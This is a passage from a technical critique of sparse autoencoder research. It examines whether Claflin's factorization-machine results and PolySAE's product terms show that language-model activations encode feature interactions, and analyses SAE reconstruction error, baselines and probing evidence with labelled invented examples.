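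A linear gain on frozen codes shows that the decoder was not optimal for those codes, because refitting the decoder with the encoder unchanged can give the same improvement. The gain doesn't show that the activations contain something a sum can't express.

Claflin's baseline kept only the SAE's 250 largest unit values, which is a likely reason for the poor fit. If the SAE had trained with more active units than that, its decoder was no longer optimal once the smaller values were removed.

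An example with invented numbers shows how a linear correction can use this. Suppose "birthday" has the direction (1, 0) and "party" has the direction (0, 1). Half of the texts about birthdays also mention a party. In that half, "birthday" has the value 1 and "party" has the value 0.8, while in the other half only "birthday" is active. Neither feature is active in texts that aren't about birthdays. An SAE that can use both units reconstructs all of these activations exactly.

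Now restrict it to one active unit. It always keeps "birthday", so it loses "party" whenever both are present.

| Birthday text | Activation | Restricted SAE | Restricted SAE with linear correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| without a party | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.4) |
| with a party | (1, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.4) |
| **Mean squared error** | | 0.32 | 0.16 |

The best linear correction adds (0, 0.4) whenever "birthday" is active, because that is the average of what the restriction removed. This halves the error, even though every activation is a plain sum with no interaction.

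The linear correction works here because birthdays and parties tend to occur together. A gain like this comes from co-occurrence, not interaction, although Claflin counts the linear part as integration.

The restriction also seems to have caused most of the error that the NFM had to correct. If the 250-unit baseline is the first SAE with most of its units removed, and the errors are on the same scale, the restriction raised the error from 0.136 to 0.3672. The NFM then removed 0.0861 of that increase, or about 37 percent, while using the SAE without the restriction would have removed all of it.

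Claflin's description suggests that the NFM also received only the 250 largest values. If it received more, the linear part's task was even easier, because it could add back the missing units directly instead of predicting them from co-occurring units.

### Why an equivalent model can still train better

The least-squares argument covers the sequential results, where the codes are fixed. In joint training the encoder changes too, so the joint model could end up with better codes than the SAE it is compared with. But if the linear part uses the values after TopK, a plain SAE with the same encoder and the decoder $D + A$ would give the same reconstruction, apart from the nonlinear part. A gain from the linear part would then mean that training had failed to find that SAE.

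This could happen because the loss depends on $D$ and $A$ only through their sum, so both matrices have the same gradient. If the optimiser treats them alike, it changes both by the same amount at every step, and their sum moves twice as far as a single decoder would. The second decoder then acts like a higher learning rate for the decoder directions.

Faster learning makes little difference if both models train until they stop improving, but Claflin's training was short. With batches of 64 sequences and windows of 50 tokens, one pass through 5 million tokens takes only about 1,600 updates. If the baseline SAE was trained for the same number of updates, it may still have been improving when training ended. The first SAE's error of 0.136 would fit this explanation if that SAE trained for longer, but the paper doesn't give its training length.

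Anyone with the trained weights could also test this argument. If both matrices receive identical updates, the difference between $A$ and $D$ should be the same at the end of training as at the beginning. If the difference changed, either the optimiser treated the matrices differently or the linear NFM didn't use the same code as the decoder.

A lower error from better training is still useful to someone who wants a good SAE. As evidence about the network, however, it tells us nothing about whether activations hold integration separately from identity. The data don't even determine how to divide a unit's linear contribution between the two. Moving any matrix $M$ from $A$ to $D$ gives

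$$(D + M)\,z + (A - M)\,z = Dz + Az$$

so the same reconstruction could come from a large decoder direction and a small linear NFM vector, or the reverse. This also affects Claflin's later evidence from the sizes of decoder directions, because the reconstruction alone doesn't fix those sizes.

### Claflin's control and the role of larger SAEs

Any extra component might lower the error, so as a control Claflin trained a second SAE directly on the errors of the first. He reports that it brought no significant improvement compared with the NFM. He could argue that if the first SAE had only been missing some directions, the second should have found them.

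The control is some evidence against a small number of rare, clean features accounting for the leftover error. But it doesn't test the second-decoder explanation. The second SAE had to learn a new set of units from the errors, while the linear NFM started from the first SAE's units and only had to adjust what each one adds. In the birthday example, refitting the decoder can correct the lost "party" contributions in one step because the "birthday" unit already exists.

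The result of the control is also hard to interpret because Claflin doesn't give its error, number of active units or length of training. A second SAE receives the errors it has to reconstruct, so even a modest one should remove some of them. If it removed almost none, it may have been poorly trained, or the errors may not be sparse. Engels et al. found that SAEs trained on the nonlinear part of SAE error do worse, and they attribute this part to something other than features the SAE has yet to learn.

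A more informative control would refit the decoder on the same codes that the NFM uses. By the least-squares argument, the refitted decoder must do at least as well as the original decoder plus the linear NFM, if both use the same data. Any improvement from the full NFM beyond the refitted decoder's would have to come from the nonlinear part.

Claflin concedes some of this. He suggests that the NFM captures both "underspecified" combinations of features that much larger SAEs could learn and genuinely nonlinear patterns that may be beyond any sparse linear code. But he concedes too little. If the linear part uses the same codes, an SAE with the same 50,000 units could already learn everything that part contributes. A larger SAE might do better still, for example by adding units for common combinations, but the linear gain doesn't depend on the extra units.

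The reconstruction evidence for dual encoding therefore depends on the nonlinear part, where the reported gains are small. Koromilas and colleagues found something similar with PolySAE, another model with product terms. They kept the linear encoder and added pairwise and triple products to the decoder, which increased the parameter count by 3 percent on GPT-2. Across four language models and three kinds of SAE, reconstruction error stayed comparable to that of ordinary SAEs.

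PolySAE builds its products differently from an NFM and was tested on other models, so its results don't show how much Claflin's nonlinear part contributed. But they make it less likely that product terms alone produce a 40 percent reduction. PolySAE did improve probing, which uses simple classifiers to identify properties of the text from the SAE's code. The classifiers' average F1 score, which combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct, rose by about 8 percent. Product terms may therefore change which units an SAE learns even when they hardly affect reconstruction.

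## Does a fitted interaction term show that the network encodes interactions?

Suppose someone repeats Claflin's experiment with a refitted decoder as the baseline, and the product terms still lower the error. The gain would be nonlinear, but it wouldn't show that the network stores interactions. Two small examples with invented numbers illustrate why. In the first, the activations are plain sums, and a product term improves the fit anyway. In the second, the activations contain a real product term, and a plain SAE fits them perfectly.

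### A product term that repairs additive data

In a simple example, three features are each either present or absent, and their directions $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Any two directions have an inner product of −½, and all three sum to zero. The activation is the plain sum $x = f_1w_1 + f_2w_2 + f_3w_3$. The SAE's encoder and decoder both use the correct directions and have no biases, so its unit values are $z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x)$.

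| Features present | Activation | Code | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | $w_1$ | (1, 0, 0) | $w_1$ |
| first and second | $w_1 + w_2$ | (½, ½, 0) | ½$(w_1 + w_2)$ |

When one feature is present, the other two units each get a weighted sum of −½, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the reconstruction is exact. When two are present, each lowers the other's reading by ½, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be.

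Now give the decoder an extra term, $2z_1z_2(w_1 + w_2)$. With one feature present it is zero. With the first two present, it equals 2 × ½ × ½ = ½ times $(w_1 + w_2)$, which is exactly the missing half. Similar terms repair the other two pairs. (If all three features are present, the activation is zero and so is the reconstruction.)

Product terms can pass the refitted-decoder control even when no features interact. Suppose there are no interactions, and half of the texts contain one feature and half contain two, with each feature and each pair equally common. The mean squared error is 0.125 with the original decoder and 0.1 with the best refitted one, which makes every direction a fifth longer. The product terms reduce the error to zero.

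The error comes from the encoder, which computes each feature value separately without accounting for the overlap between directions. A slower method could search for non-negative feature values that reconstruct the activation. For $w_1 + w_2$, the solutions are $(1+t,\,1+t,\,t)$ for any $t \geq 0$, and the smallest of these is the true one, (1, 1, 0). The product term corrects the SAE encoder's error, so it is not evidence about how the network combines concepts.

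SAEs make larger mistakes than this on additive data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) generated activations as exact sums of known features and compared SAEs with FISTA, a sparse optimisation method. Given the true directions, FISTA recovered the features almost perfectly, including in combinations that the training data left out. The SAEs failed on those combinations, and replacing their encoders with FISTA didn't close the gap because their learned decoder directions were substantially wrong. A component that learns to correct such an SAE therefore has a lot of error to correct even when the data contain no interactions.

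### A plain SAE that fits a real interaction

In the earlier example of a product term, the activation was (0, 0) with neither concept, (1, 0) with "surprise", (0, 1) with "birthday" and (0.5, 1.5) with both. A basic SAE with three units reproduces all four exactly:

| Unit | Value | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| surprise | $\mathrm{ReLU}(1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 0.5)$ | (1, 0) |
| birthday | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ | (0, 1) |
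| both | $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2 - 2)$ | (−0.5, 0.5) |

For (0.5, 1.5), all three units have the value 1, and their directions add up to the activation. The third unit replaces the product $f_1f_2$.

A different additive dictionary needs only one active unit per text. It gives the pair its own direction, (0.5, 1.5), and uses the "surprise" and "birthday" units only when their concept appears alone. A TopK SAE with K = 1 could reach zero error this way. But its "surprise" unit would be zero for surprise birthdays, which makes it a poor detector of surprise. This is feature absorption again, but caused by a real interaction.

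So a product decoder and two different additive dictionaries all have zero error on the same data. Choosing between them requires another criterion, such as the number of active units or how well each unit tracks its concept. Reconstruction can be a misleading guide to how well units track their concepts. In *SynthSAEBench (2026)*, which tests SAEs on synthetic data, variance explained rose for most types of SAE as the features became more correlated. The paper relates this to earlier findings that SAEs can improve their reconstructions by mixing correlated features.

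### What graded strengths and unseen pairs could add

Part of the difficulty is that when features are simply present or absent, each combination produces only one activation. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proved that if the feature values in an additive code are varied enough, no other sparse dictionary can describe all the activations with fewer active features. A dictionary with fewer directions would need at least twice as many for some inputs. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ features, and that the directions allow sparse codes to be recovered.

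"Varied enough" means that, for any $K$ features, the combinations of values that occur don't all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. Graded values can satisfy this condition, but on/off features fail it when $K$ is at least 2, because they give only finitely many combinations and each one lies on a line through the origin.

But even with graded values, the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover conjunctions, the features on which the two views disagree. The theorem also requires any $K$ features to occur together without the rest, and a feature for "surprise and birthday together" can never occur without "surprise" and "birthday".

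A separate theorem by Peng and colleagues predicts that when one feature occurs only if a broader one does, large enough SAEs will recover both the narrower and the broader feature. They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units. In three hierarchies, such as geography and species, recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest sizes. This makes it more plausible that an SAE can have a unit for a combination alongside units for its parts, as the additive view requires.

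Graded strengths also allow a more direct check. In the example with three directions, halving the strength of both features halves the missing part of the reconstruction but cuts the product term to a quarter, so the term that was exact at full strength repairs only half of the remaining error. If the activations contain a real product term, however, its contribution also falls to a quarter. For this check, researchers need to know the strengths from the texts, since the SAE's own values may be wrong.

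An additive SAE could still come close to a graded product. The identity

$$f_1f_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(f_1+f_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(f_1-f_2)^2$$

turns the product into two squares, and a few straight segments approximate each square well. If the pair's vector is perpendicular to the directions of both concepts, six extra ReLU units are enough to match the product to within 0.016 for strengths between 0 and 1. The additive description would survive, but it would need several more active units to say what one product says, and most of those units would have no clear meaning.

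Testing on pairs that never occurred in training doesn't settle whether the network encodes interactions, even though only a product decoder has a vector ready for those pairs. A plain SAE's failure on new pairs isn't evidence of interaction, since the SAEs of Barin-Pacela and colleagues failed on them with purely additive data. A product decoder's success isn't enough either, because the repair in the first example follows the same rule for every pair, so a model that learned the rule from two pairs could apply it correctly to the third.

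Examining the direction of the correction may be more useful. If an encoder finds the right features but gets their strengths wrong, the error is a weighted sum of those features' directions. An interaction can add a component outside their span, but so can a missed feature that tends to occur with the pair, such as "party" with "surprise" and "birthday". The test texts would therefore have to vary such features independently of the pair.

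Repeated training can rule out some fitted terms. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders (2026)* calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give approximately the same directions and codes, apart from their order and sign. It treats this as a precondition for finding the true features. The same standard could apply to pair vectors, since two runs that give different vectors for the same pair can't both describe the network correctly. Agreement between runs would be weaker evidence, because every run on the three-direction data could find the same unnecessary product.

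In their work on bilinear autoencoders, Dooms and colleagues treat their hypotheses about the form of representations as assumptions needed for dictionary learning. They say that whether real networks satisfy these assumptions is a separate empirical question.

### PolySAE's decoder

PolySAE, which Koromilas and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is an independent case of training a sparse code together with interaction terms. Its decoder has a quadratic and a cubic part:

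$$\hat{x} = b + Az + \lambda_2\,C_2\,(p * p) + \lambda_3\,C_3\,(p * p * p)$$

Here $*$ means multiplying entry by entry, $p$ is a short list of numbers computed from the code, and $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are learned weights for the two nonlinear parts.

For GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 entries, each of the 16,384 units has a learned list of 768 numbers. The decoder multiplies each unit's list by the unit's value and adds the lists together entry by entry, which gives 768 sums. A matrix $C_1$ turns these sums into the linear part, $Az$. The first 64 sums form $p$. The decoder squares and cubes each of them, and the matrices $C_2$ and $C_3$ map the results back to the size of the activation.

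Squaring the sums produces the pairwise products, as in an NFM. But PolySAE doesn't subtract each unit's own square, so its nonlinear part can be nonzero even when only one unit is active. Like Claflin's printed formula, this nonlinear part can change how a single concept's contribution grows with its strength, so any benefit might not involve combinations at all.

Sharing the lists keeps the decoder small, much as the short vectors do in an NFM. PolySAE adds roughly 690,000 parameters to an SAE of 25 million, and only about 98,000 of these belong to the quadratic and cubic parts. But sharing the lists also confines all the pair vectors for GPT-2 to the same 64-dimensional subspace.

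Most of the added parameters are in $C_1$, which belongs to the linear part. The matrix $A$ can represent the same dictionaries as an ordinary decoder, but it is the product of $C_1$ and $U$, the matrix that holds the units' lists, so it trains differently. A change to $C_1$ moves all the decoder directions at once. After every update, the training procedure also restores the 768 columns of $U$ to unit length and makes them perpendicular. PolySAE therefore changes how the linear dictionary is trained as well as adding products to it, which makes its results harder to interpret.

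### Similar reconstruction, better probes

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. They trained on 300 million tokens for GPT-2 and 500 million for the others, with K = 64. For each model they used TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more units than others. Matryoshka trains nested sets of units so that the smaller sets also reconstruct well by themselves.

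Across the 12 comparisons, PolySAE's reconstruction error was higher in seven, lower in three and the same to two decimal places in two. All three reductions were with Matryoshka SAEs. The increases were mostly small, for example from 0.52 to 0.55 for TopK on GPT-2. When the researchers substituted the reconstructions into the models, loss recovered differed by at most 0.003.

PolySAE with $\lambda_2 = \lambda_3 = 0$ is an ordinary SAE, so the best possible PolySAE fits the training data at least as well as the best possible SAE. Since PolySAE sometimes had a higher error, training must have failed to find the best PolySAE in some of these cases. Small differences in error therefore reflect training as much as the activations. But if product terms made up a large part of the activations, we'd still expect a decoder with products to show a clear gain. It didn't, and making $p$ longer than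 64 entries brought no improvement on GPT-2. This counts against large pairwise terms in the layers studied, at least of the kind that a few shared directions can describe.

The gain was in probing. For each classification task, such as identifying the language of a text, the researchers gave the classifier only the unit whose average value differed most between the two classes. The F1 score rose by an average of 8.3 percentage points across the 12 comparisons, ranging from 0.7 points for TopK on Gemma, the largest model, to 12.3 for BatchTopK on GPT-2 and Pythia-410M.

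When the classifier could use five units, PolySAE's average lead over ordinary SAEs shrank to 5.5 points, based on combining the paper's two sets of probing figures. For TopK on Gemma, the ordinary SAE was 7 points ahead. Part of PolySAE's benefit therefore comes from gathering information about a class into one unit, whereas an ordinary SAE may spread it over several.

Product terms could plausibly cause this. In the second example, an additive SAE could use fewer active units by activating the "surprise" unit only for surprises without birthdays. A product decoder can keep that unit active for all surprises, with or without a birthday, and use the product term to make the adjustment, so a probe on "surprise" works better. Koromilas and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the nonlinear terms absorb variation that would otherwise split units by context.

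The changed linear dictionary could also cause it. The paper doesn't include the control that would test this, a PolySAE with the same shared lists and the same restrictions on them, but with the quadratic and cubic parts switched off. In its test of individual design choices on GPT-2, the first version has an F1 score of 76.0 and the final one 77.9, compared with 67.1 for an ordinary TopK SAE. Every version includes both the shared lists and the products, so these scores don't separate their effects.

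Probing scores are also weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's features. Shi and colleagues describe work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. PolySAE's other advantage is that the distance between the unit values of different classes is 2 to 10 times as large. This comparison is fair only if the two codes have the same scale, because doubling every unit value doubles the distance without making the classes any easier to tell apart.

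### Interaction strength and co-occurrence

Koromilas and colleagues argue that the learned products represent composition rather than co-occurrence. In the GPT-2 TopK model, they measured the strength of each pair by the length of its vector in the quadratic part. This strength had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often both units were active in a million web documents. For an ordinary SAE, the covariance of two units' values had a correlation of 0.82 with the same kind of count.

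The two figures measure different things. The covariance depends on how often two units are active together, so it is bound to follow co-occurrence closely. The length of a pair vector depends only on the decoder's weights and describes what the pair would add if it occurred. A closer counterpart to this length in an ordinary SAE would be another property of the weights, such as the overlap between two decoder directions.

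Dual encoding predicts a low correlation, but random weights would also give a correlation near zero. So would the repair in the three-direction example, because it has the same strength for every pair, however often the pair occurs. The correlation of 0.06 does make it unlikely that the products are a copy of the co-occurrence counts, which was a reasonable worry.

Of about 50 million pairs among the 10,000 most active units, 292,361 had more than negligible strength. The researchers then asked GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, to rate from 0 to 1 whether 70,000 of these pairs made sense, and 8,550, or 12 percent, scored above 0.9. In one example, a unit for "star" and a unit for "coffee" or "tea" are both active on the word "Starbucks". In the same place, an ordinary SAE had a unit for "Apple" and "Google".

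The researchers conclude from this that PolySAE adds at least 8,550 compositional concepts. However, GPT-4o-mini saw only the words that most activate each unit and some sentences in which both units were active. It rated how well each sentence matched the concept that the two units suggest together. It had no information about the pair's vector, so a high score shows that the two units are active in fitting places, but not that the product adds the combined meaning. Two units of an ordinary SAE might score as well. The paper gives no success rate for such pairs, or for PolySAE pairs with negligible strength, so we can't tell whether 12 percent is high.

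### What the steering test changes

Editing the network's activations with the learned products would be stronger evidence. Koromilas and colleagues chose 27 combined concepts from their examples and wrote 12 prompts for each, giving 324 cases. While GPT-2 continued a prompt, they added a multiple of the vector $d_i + d_j$ to its activation at every token, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the decoder directions of the concept's two units. They checked how highly the model ranked a target word as the next token.

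PolySAE's vectors improved the target's rank in 230 of the 324 cases and worsened it in 3. Averaged by concept, they beat no steering for all 27 and an ordinary SAE's vectors for 21. For a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline, adding PolySAE's "Canada" and "oil" directions produced "Keystone XL", while the ordinary SAE's directions produced "Trans Mountain pipeline". (The second answer is also a Canadian oil pipeline, so the ordinary SAE hadn't missed the combination completely.)

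But $d_i + d_j$ contains only the first-order directions. The edit doesn't use the interaction term, which is the vector that the quadratic part assigns to the pair. The test therefore shows that PolySAE's linear dictionary works better than an ordinary one for these concepts. It doesn't support the paper's claim that the learned interaction directions steer the model. The choice of concepts also favours PolySAE, since they come from examples that its own interactions produced.

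The researchers compared the same sums with a direction estimated from the network's activations. They calculated this direction by taking the average activation in 20 sentences that contain the concept and subtracting the average in 20 that don't. The mean cosine similarity was 0.37 for PolySAE and 0.31 for the ordinary SAE. If the pair's vector represents the combined meaning, adding it should bring the sum closer to the estimated direction. Checking this would test the product term directly, as would steering with and without the pair's vector.

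A combined effect larger than the sum of two separate effects could still arise after the edited layer. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) studied such effects in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, using SAEs with linear decoders. For each prompt, they removed the contributions of different subsets of the 16 most active units from the activation and recorded how the model's output changed. The edits add up exactly in the activation, so any interaction in the output must come from later computation.

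The researchers found some interaction in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, though often very little. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, adding up the effects of single units left about 2 percent of the variation in the output unexplained. In all 18 main settings, including pairs of units improved predictions of which unseen subsets would have larger effects. Pairs mattered more when the researchers combined steering directions on a set of exam questions, where including them raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.59 to 0.78.

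Ma and colleagues cite PolySAE but don't test it. Their results fit well with the additive view. Predicting the effect of an edit may therefore require interaction terms even if the activations have none.

### Why Claflin's error fell and PolySAE's didn't

Claflin reported that joint training lowered error by 41.3 percent, while PolySAE's error hardly changed. The two experiments differ in many ways besides the models used.

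| | Claflin's joint model | PolySAE |
|---|---|---|
| Active units | 1,024 of 50,000 | 64 of 16,384 |
| Active pairs per token | 523,776 | about 2,016 |
| Training tokens | 5 million | 300 to 500 million |
| Linear part | SAE decoder plus a second matrix | one dictionary built from shared lists |
| Nonlinear part | products followed by a small network | squares and cubes |
| Change in reconstruction error | 41.3 percent lower | mostly within a few percent |

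The second matrix in Claflin's linear part seems the most likely reason, since linear corrections also dominated in his sequential experiment. PolySAE has no equivalent. If the second matrix mainly made the decoder learn faster, Claflin's short training would have exaggerated its benefit. With batches of 4,096 tokens, PolySAE gets between 73,000 and 122,000 updates, compared with about 1,600 for Claflin, so an advantage in speed has much more time to disappear.

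An explanation more favourable to dual encoding is that Claflin's model could use many more interactions. With 1,024 active units per token instead of 64, there are about 260 times as many active pairs. If activations contain a great many weak interactions, PolySAE's sparser codes would miss most of them. The small network after the products could also fit combinations that squares and cubes can't. Both explanations require the nonlinear part to account for much of the 41.3 percent, and Claflin's figures don't show whether it does.

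## What the errors of sparse autoencoders contain

If activations contain product terms that an SAE can't express, at least some of those terms should end up in the SAE's error. Claflin argues that they do, and that the errors reflect missing integration structure "rather than random noise or capacity limitations". He bases this on an earlier finding that SAE errors disturb a model's output more than their size would suggest.

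### Errors that do more harm than random ones

In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that the errors in SAE reconstructions change the output of GPT-2 small more than random errors of the same size. He substituted the reconstructions into one layer at a time, over about 2 million tokens, and measured the KL divergence from the model's original predictions. Depending on the layer, this produced 2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as moving each activation the same distance in a random direction. SAE training treats all errors of the same length as equally bad, even though their effects on the model differ.

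The gap remained when Gurnee changed the activation of only one token, so it didn't come from errors adding up over a passage. Reconstructions that were too short didn't explain it either. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) recall in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that the result puzzled interpretability researchers.

But an error can easily cause more KL divergence than a random change of the same length. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the length, counting only the part of the change that affects the model's output. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the output responds equally to 192 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions and ignores the rest. A random change has on average a quarter of its squared length in those 192 dimensions. An error of the same length with three quarters of its squared length there would cause three times the KL divergence.

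A ratio of 3 shows that SAE errors lie disproportionately along directions the model uses. Missing interactions could cause this, but so could features that the SAE left out or reconstructed at the wrong strength, since those errors also lie along feature directions. The test rules out evenly spread noise but not capacity limitations, which Claflin's argument requires it to rule out.

### A fairer baseline

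Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that moving a GPT-2 activation towards another real activation affected the output sooner than moving it towards a random vector with similar statistics. They didn't test SAE errors, but their result suggested that the effect of a change on the output depends heavily on its direction.

Lee and Heimersheim later found a flaw in that experiment. Moving from $x$ towards $x'$ means adding a multiple of $x' - x$, which removes some of the original activation as well as adding some of the new one. Heimersheim has since written in a note on the earlier post that he is less confident in its result.

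For a fairer comparison with SAE errors, Lee and Heimersheim took the difference between two unrelated activations, $x_1 - x_2$, and added it to a third at the length of the SAE error. On the additive view, this difference is

$$x_1 - x_2 \approx \sum_i \big(f_i(x_1) - f_i(x_2)\big)\,d_i$$

which is a sum of feature directions, with the fixed offset cancelled out. They also tried differences between random vectors that had the same mean and covariance as real activations.

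Against either baseline, the SAE's KL divergence no longer looked unusually high on average, though the match varied a lot between layers. At layer 6 it was nearly the same as the random-vector version. In a forum version of the report (2024), Lee says the variation could come from the baseline, the SAEs or the layers themselves. Engels et al. later overstated the results by summarising this work and Heimersheim and Mendel's as showing that the effect disappears. The match is uneven, and only the later of the two experiments tested SAE errors.

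The two baselines also had very similar effects, even though the random vectors contain no features and match real activations only in how much they vary in each direction. Most of Gurnee's gap therefore seems to arise because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which his random changes didn't reflect. This removes the main reason to think that the errors must contain some special structure, but it isn't evidence against dual encoding, because if activations contain product terms, so do the differences between them.

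Lee and Heimersheim also found that errors of a given length disturbed the output more when they came from ordinary SAEs with fewer active units. This could be because a sparser SAE has to leave out more features. SAEs trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation had the opposite problem to the one Gurnee found, since their errors were often large but had little effect on the output.

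### Claflin's results on the same test

Claflin used only Gurnee's random baseline. His SAE's error produced 2.99 times as much KL divergence as a random error, and adding the sequential NFM lowered the ratio by 29.8 percent, to 2.1.

Much of this reduction would follow from a smaller error of any kind. The sequential NFM lowered the squared error by 23.4 percent. If KL divergence fell in proportion and the random baseline stayed the same, the ratio would drop from 2.99 to about 2.29. That would account for roughly four fifths of the improvement, assuming both figures describe the same models. Without the fairer baseline, we also can't tell whether a ratio of 2.1 is still unusual.

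Claflin also measured the two parts of the NFM separately. The last column of this table is the combined reduction minus the linear part's reduction.

| Measure | Linear part alone | Nonlinear part alone | Both | Added by the nonlinear part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, sequential | 29.8% | 0.9% | 29.8% | less than 0.1 points |
| KL divergence, joint | 50.9% | 8.6% | 51.9% | 1.0 points |
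| Cross-entropy loss, joint | 25.7% | 4.2% | 26.2% | 0.5 points |

Under joint training, the nonlinear part adds one percentage point to the KL improvement once the linear part is present, or about 2 percent of the total improvement. The headline figure of 16.5 percent doesn't show this, because it appears to be the reduction from the nonlinear part alone divided by the combined reduction. By the same calculation, the linear part achieves 98 percent, so the shares add up to almost 115 percent. The sum exceeds 100 percent because the linear part already provides 7.6 of the nonlinear part's 8.6 points. For cross-entropy loss, the nonlinear part likewise achieves 16 percent of the improvement alone but adds only 2 percent once the linear part is present.

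When testing for dual encoding, it makes sense to credit the overlap to the linear part first, because only a gain beyond what a refitted decoder provides might require interactions. For other purposes, the overlap arguably belongs to the nonlinear part just as much.

In the sequential experiment, Claflin reports a t-value of 1,375.8 for the nonlinear part's 0.9 percent reduction and 806.3 for the linear part's 29.8 percent reduction. The higher t-value doesn't mean the nonlinear effect is larger, because with 17.8 million measurements, even a tiny effect is highly significant if it is consistent.

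The baseline for the joint percentages is also unclear. If Claflin got it by switching off both parts of the NFM, the remaining SAE had learned to rely on them. Its output would be worse than an ordinary SAE's, and all the percentages would overstate the improvement.

### How much of the error is linearly predictable

Engels et al. studied the errors directly. They used 329 published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. For each SAE, they fitted the best linear prediction of the error from the original activation:

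$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx + c$$

They fitted $B$ and $c$ on 150,000 activations and tested them on the rest. The prediction's $R^2$ ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, which the paper's abstract summarises as about half of the error. It was lower for SAEs with more units or more active units. Another linear function of the activation predicted the squared length of the error much better, with an $R^2$ between 0.70 and 0.95, which the abstract summarises as over 90 percent.

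Shi and colleagues point out that Engels et al. got the "half" by calculating $R^2$ for each entry of the error and then averaging, which isn't the same as the predictable share of the total variance. Suppose an error has two entries with variances of 9 and 1, and a linear map predicts 20 percent of the variance in the first and 80 percent in the second. The average is 50 percent, but the map predicts only 26 percent of the total variance.

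Missing features are one source of predictable error. If an SAE has no unit for a feature that is perpendicular to the others, the error includes the activation's component along that feature's direction, and this component is a linear function of the activation. Shrinkage also causes predictable error, but it can't explain most of the result. If the errors were just shortened copies of the activations, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, but Engels et al. found a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 between the two.

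We can't assume that the predictable part of the error consists of missing features and the unpredictable part of missing interactions. The error is predicted from the activation, which would already contain any product terms, and not from the SAE's code. Three small examples with invented numbers show how little we can learn about interactions from this split.

| Activations | Interaction present? | Share of the SAE error that is linearly predictable |
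|---|---|---|
| Three overlapping features, with one or two present | no | 50% |
| "Surprise" and "birthday", with a product term in the same plane | yes | 70% |
| "Surprise" and "birthday", with a product term in its own direction | yes | 100% |

The first row is the earlier case of three directions 120 degrees apart, where the encoder misreads pairs of features. Half of the error is unpredictable, even though the activations are exact sums. In the second row, the activation when both concepts are present is (0.5, 1.5), as before, and an SAE that reads both concepts correctly misses the product term. A linear map can predict 70 percent of that error when the four combinations are equally common. In the third row, the product term has its own dimension, which predicts the error perfectly.

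### The remainder

Engels et al. call whatever the linear map can't predict *nonlinear error*. At the middle layers they studied in most detail (layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B), nonlinear error stayed a roughly constant share of the activation's variance as the SAEs grew with the number of active units fixed, while the linear error shrank. At other layers the nonlinear error also fell somewhat.

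Shi and colleagues give the curve that Engels et al. fitted to the total unexplained variance at layer 20. For an SAE with $n$ units, it is

$$0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

This gives about 31 percent for 16,000 units and 22 percent for a million. The curve never drops below 18.6 percent, but that floor is extrapolated beyond the SAEs that Engels et al. measured.

Engels et al. trained a new SAE on each part of the error to see whether the two parts differed in kind. The errors came from a 16,000-unit SAE for which the two parts were about equally large. The new SAEs left 59 percent of the variance unexplained in the nonlinear part and 54 percent in the linear part. The units of the SAE trained on the nonlinear part were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable, measured by how well a language model could use a description of a unit to predict when it fires.

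These differences are modest, and the SAE trained on the nonlinear part still explained 41 percent of it. This makes it more likely that poor training explains why the second SAE in Claflin's control brought no significant improvement.

The length of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict. Engels et al. take this as a sign that the nonlinear error isn't a sparse sum of features, because the squared length of such a sum should be nearly linear in the activation. For example, if perpendicular features are either off or have a fixed strength $s_i$, each active feature adds $s_i^2$ to the squared length, and a linear readout can add up these contributions. But the nonlinear error is what remained after Engels et al. removed everything a linear map could predict. Even if the original error contained many missing features, that step should have removed most of them.

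They then added each part back to the reconstruction and ran the model. Each part reduced the cross-entropy loss by about as much as expected for its size, with the linear part perhaps reducing it slightly more. If the nonlinear error held information about combinations that was especially important to the model, restoring it should have reduced the loss by more than expected for its size.

### Testing the split on artificial activations

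In an appendix, Engels et al. propose that SAE error has three sources. Some comes from features the SAE hasn't learned, and some from *dense* structure that a few feature directions can't describe. They call the rest *introduced* error, meaning mistakes the SAE makes with the features it has learned. They suspect the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error.

Gemma's true features are unknown, so the researchers tested the linear prediction on artificial activations. For these they used the reconstructions of a 16,000-unit SAE, which are exact sums of known directions. They hid some of the SAE's units to imitate unlearned features, added random noise to the activations to imitate dense structure, and added noise to the remaining units' reconstructions to imitate introduced error. Then they checked whether they could recover the amount of each from the linear prediction.

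| Noise added to | Correlation with estimated dense error | Correlation with estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| activations | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| reconstructions | 0.10 | 0.90 |

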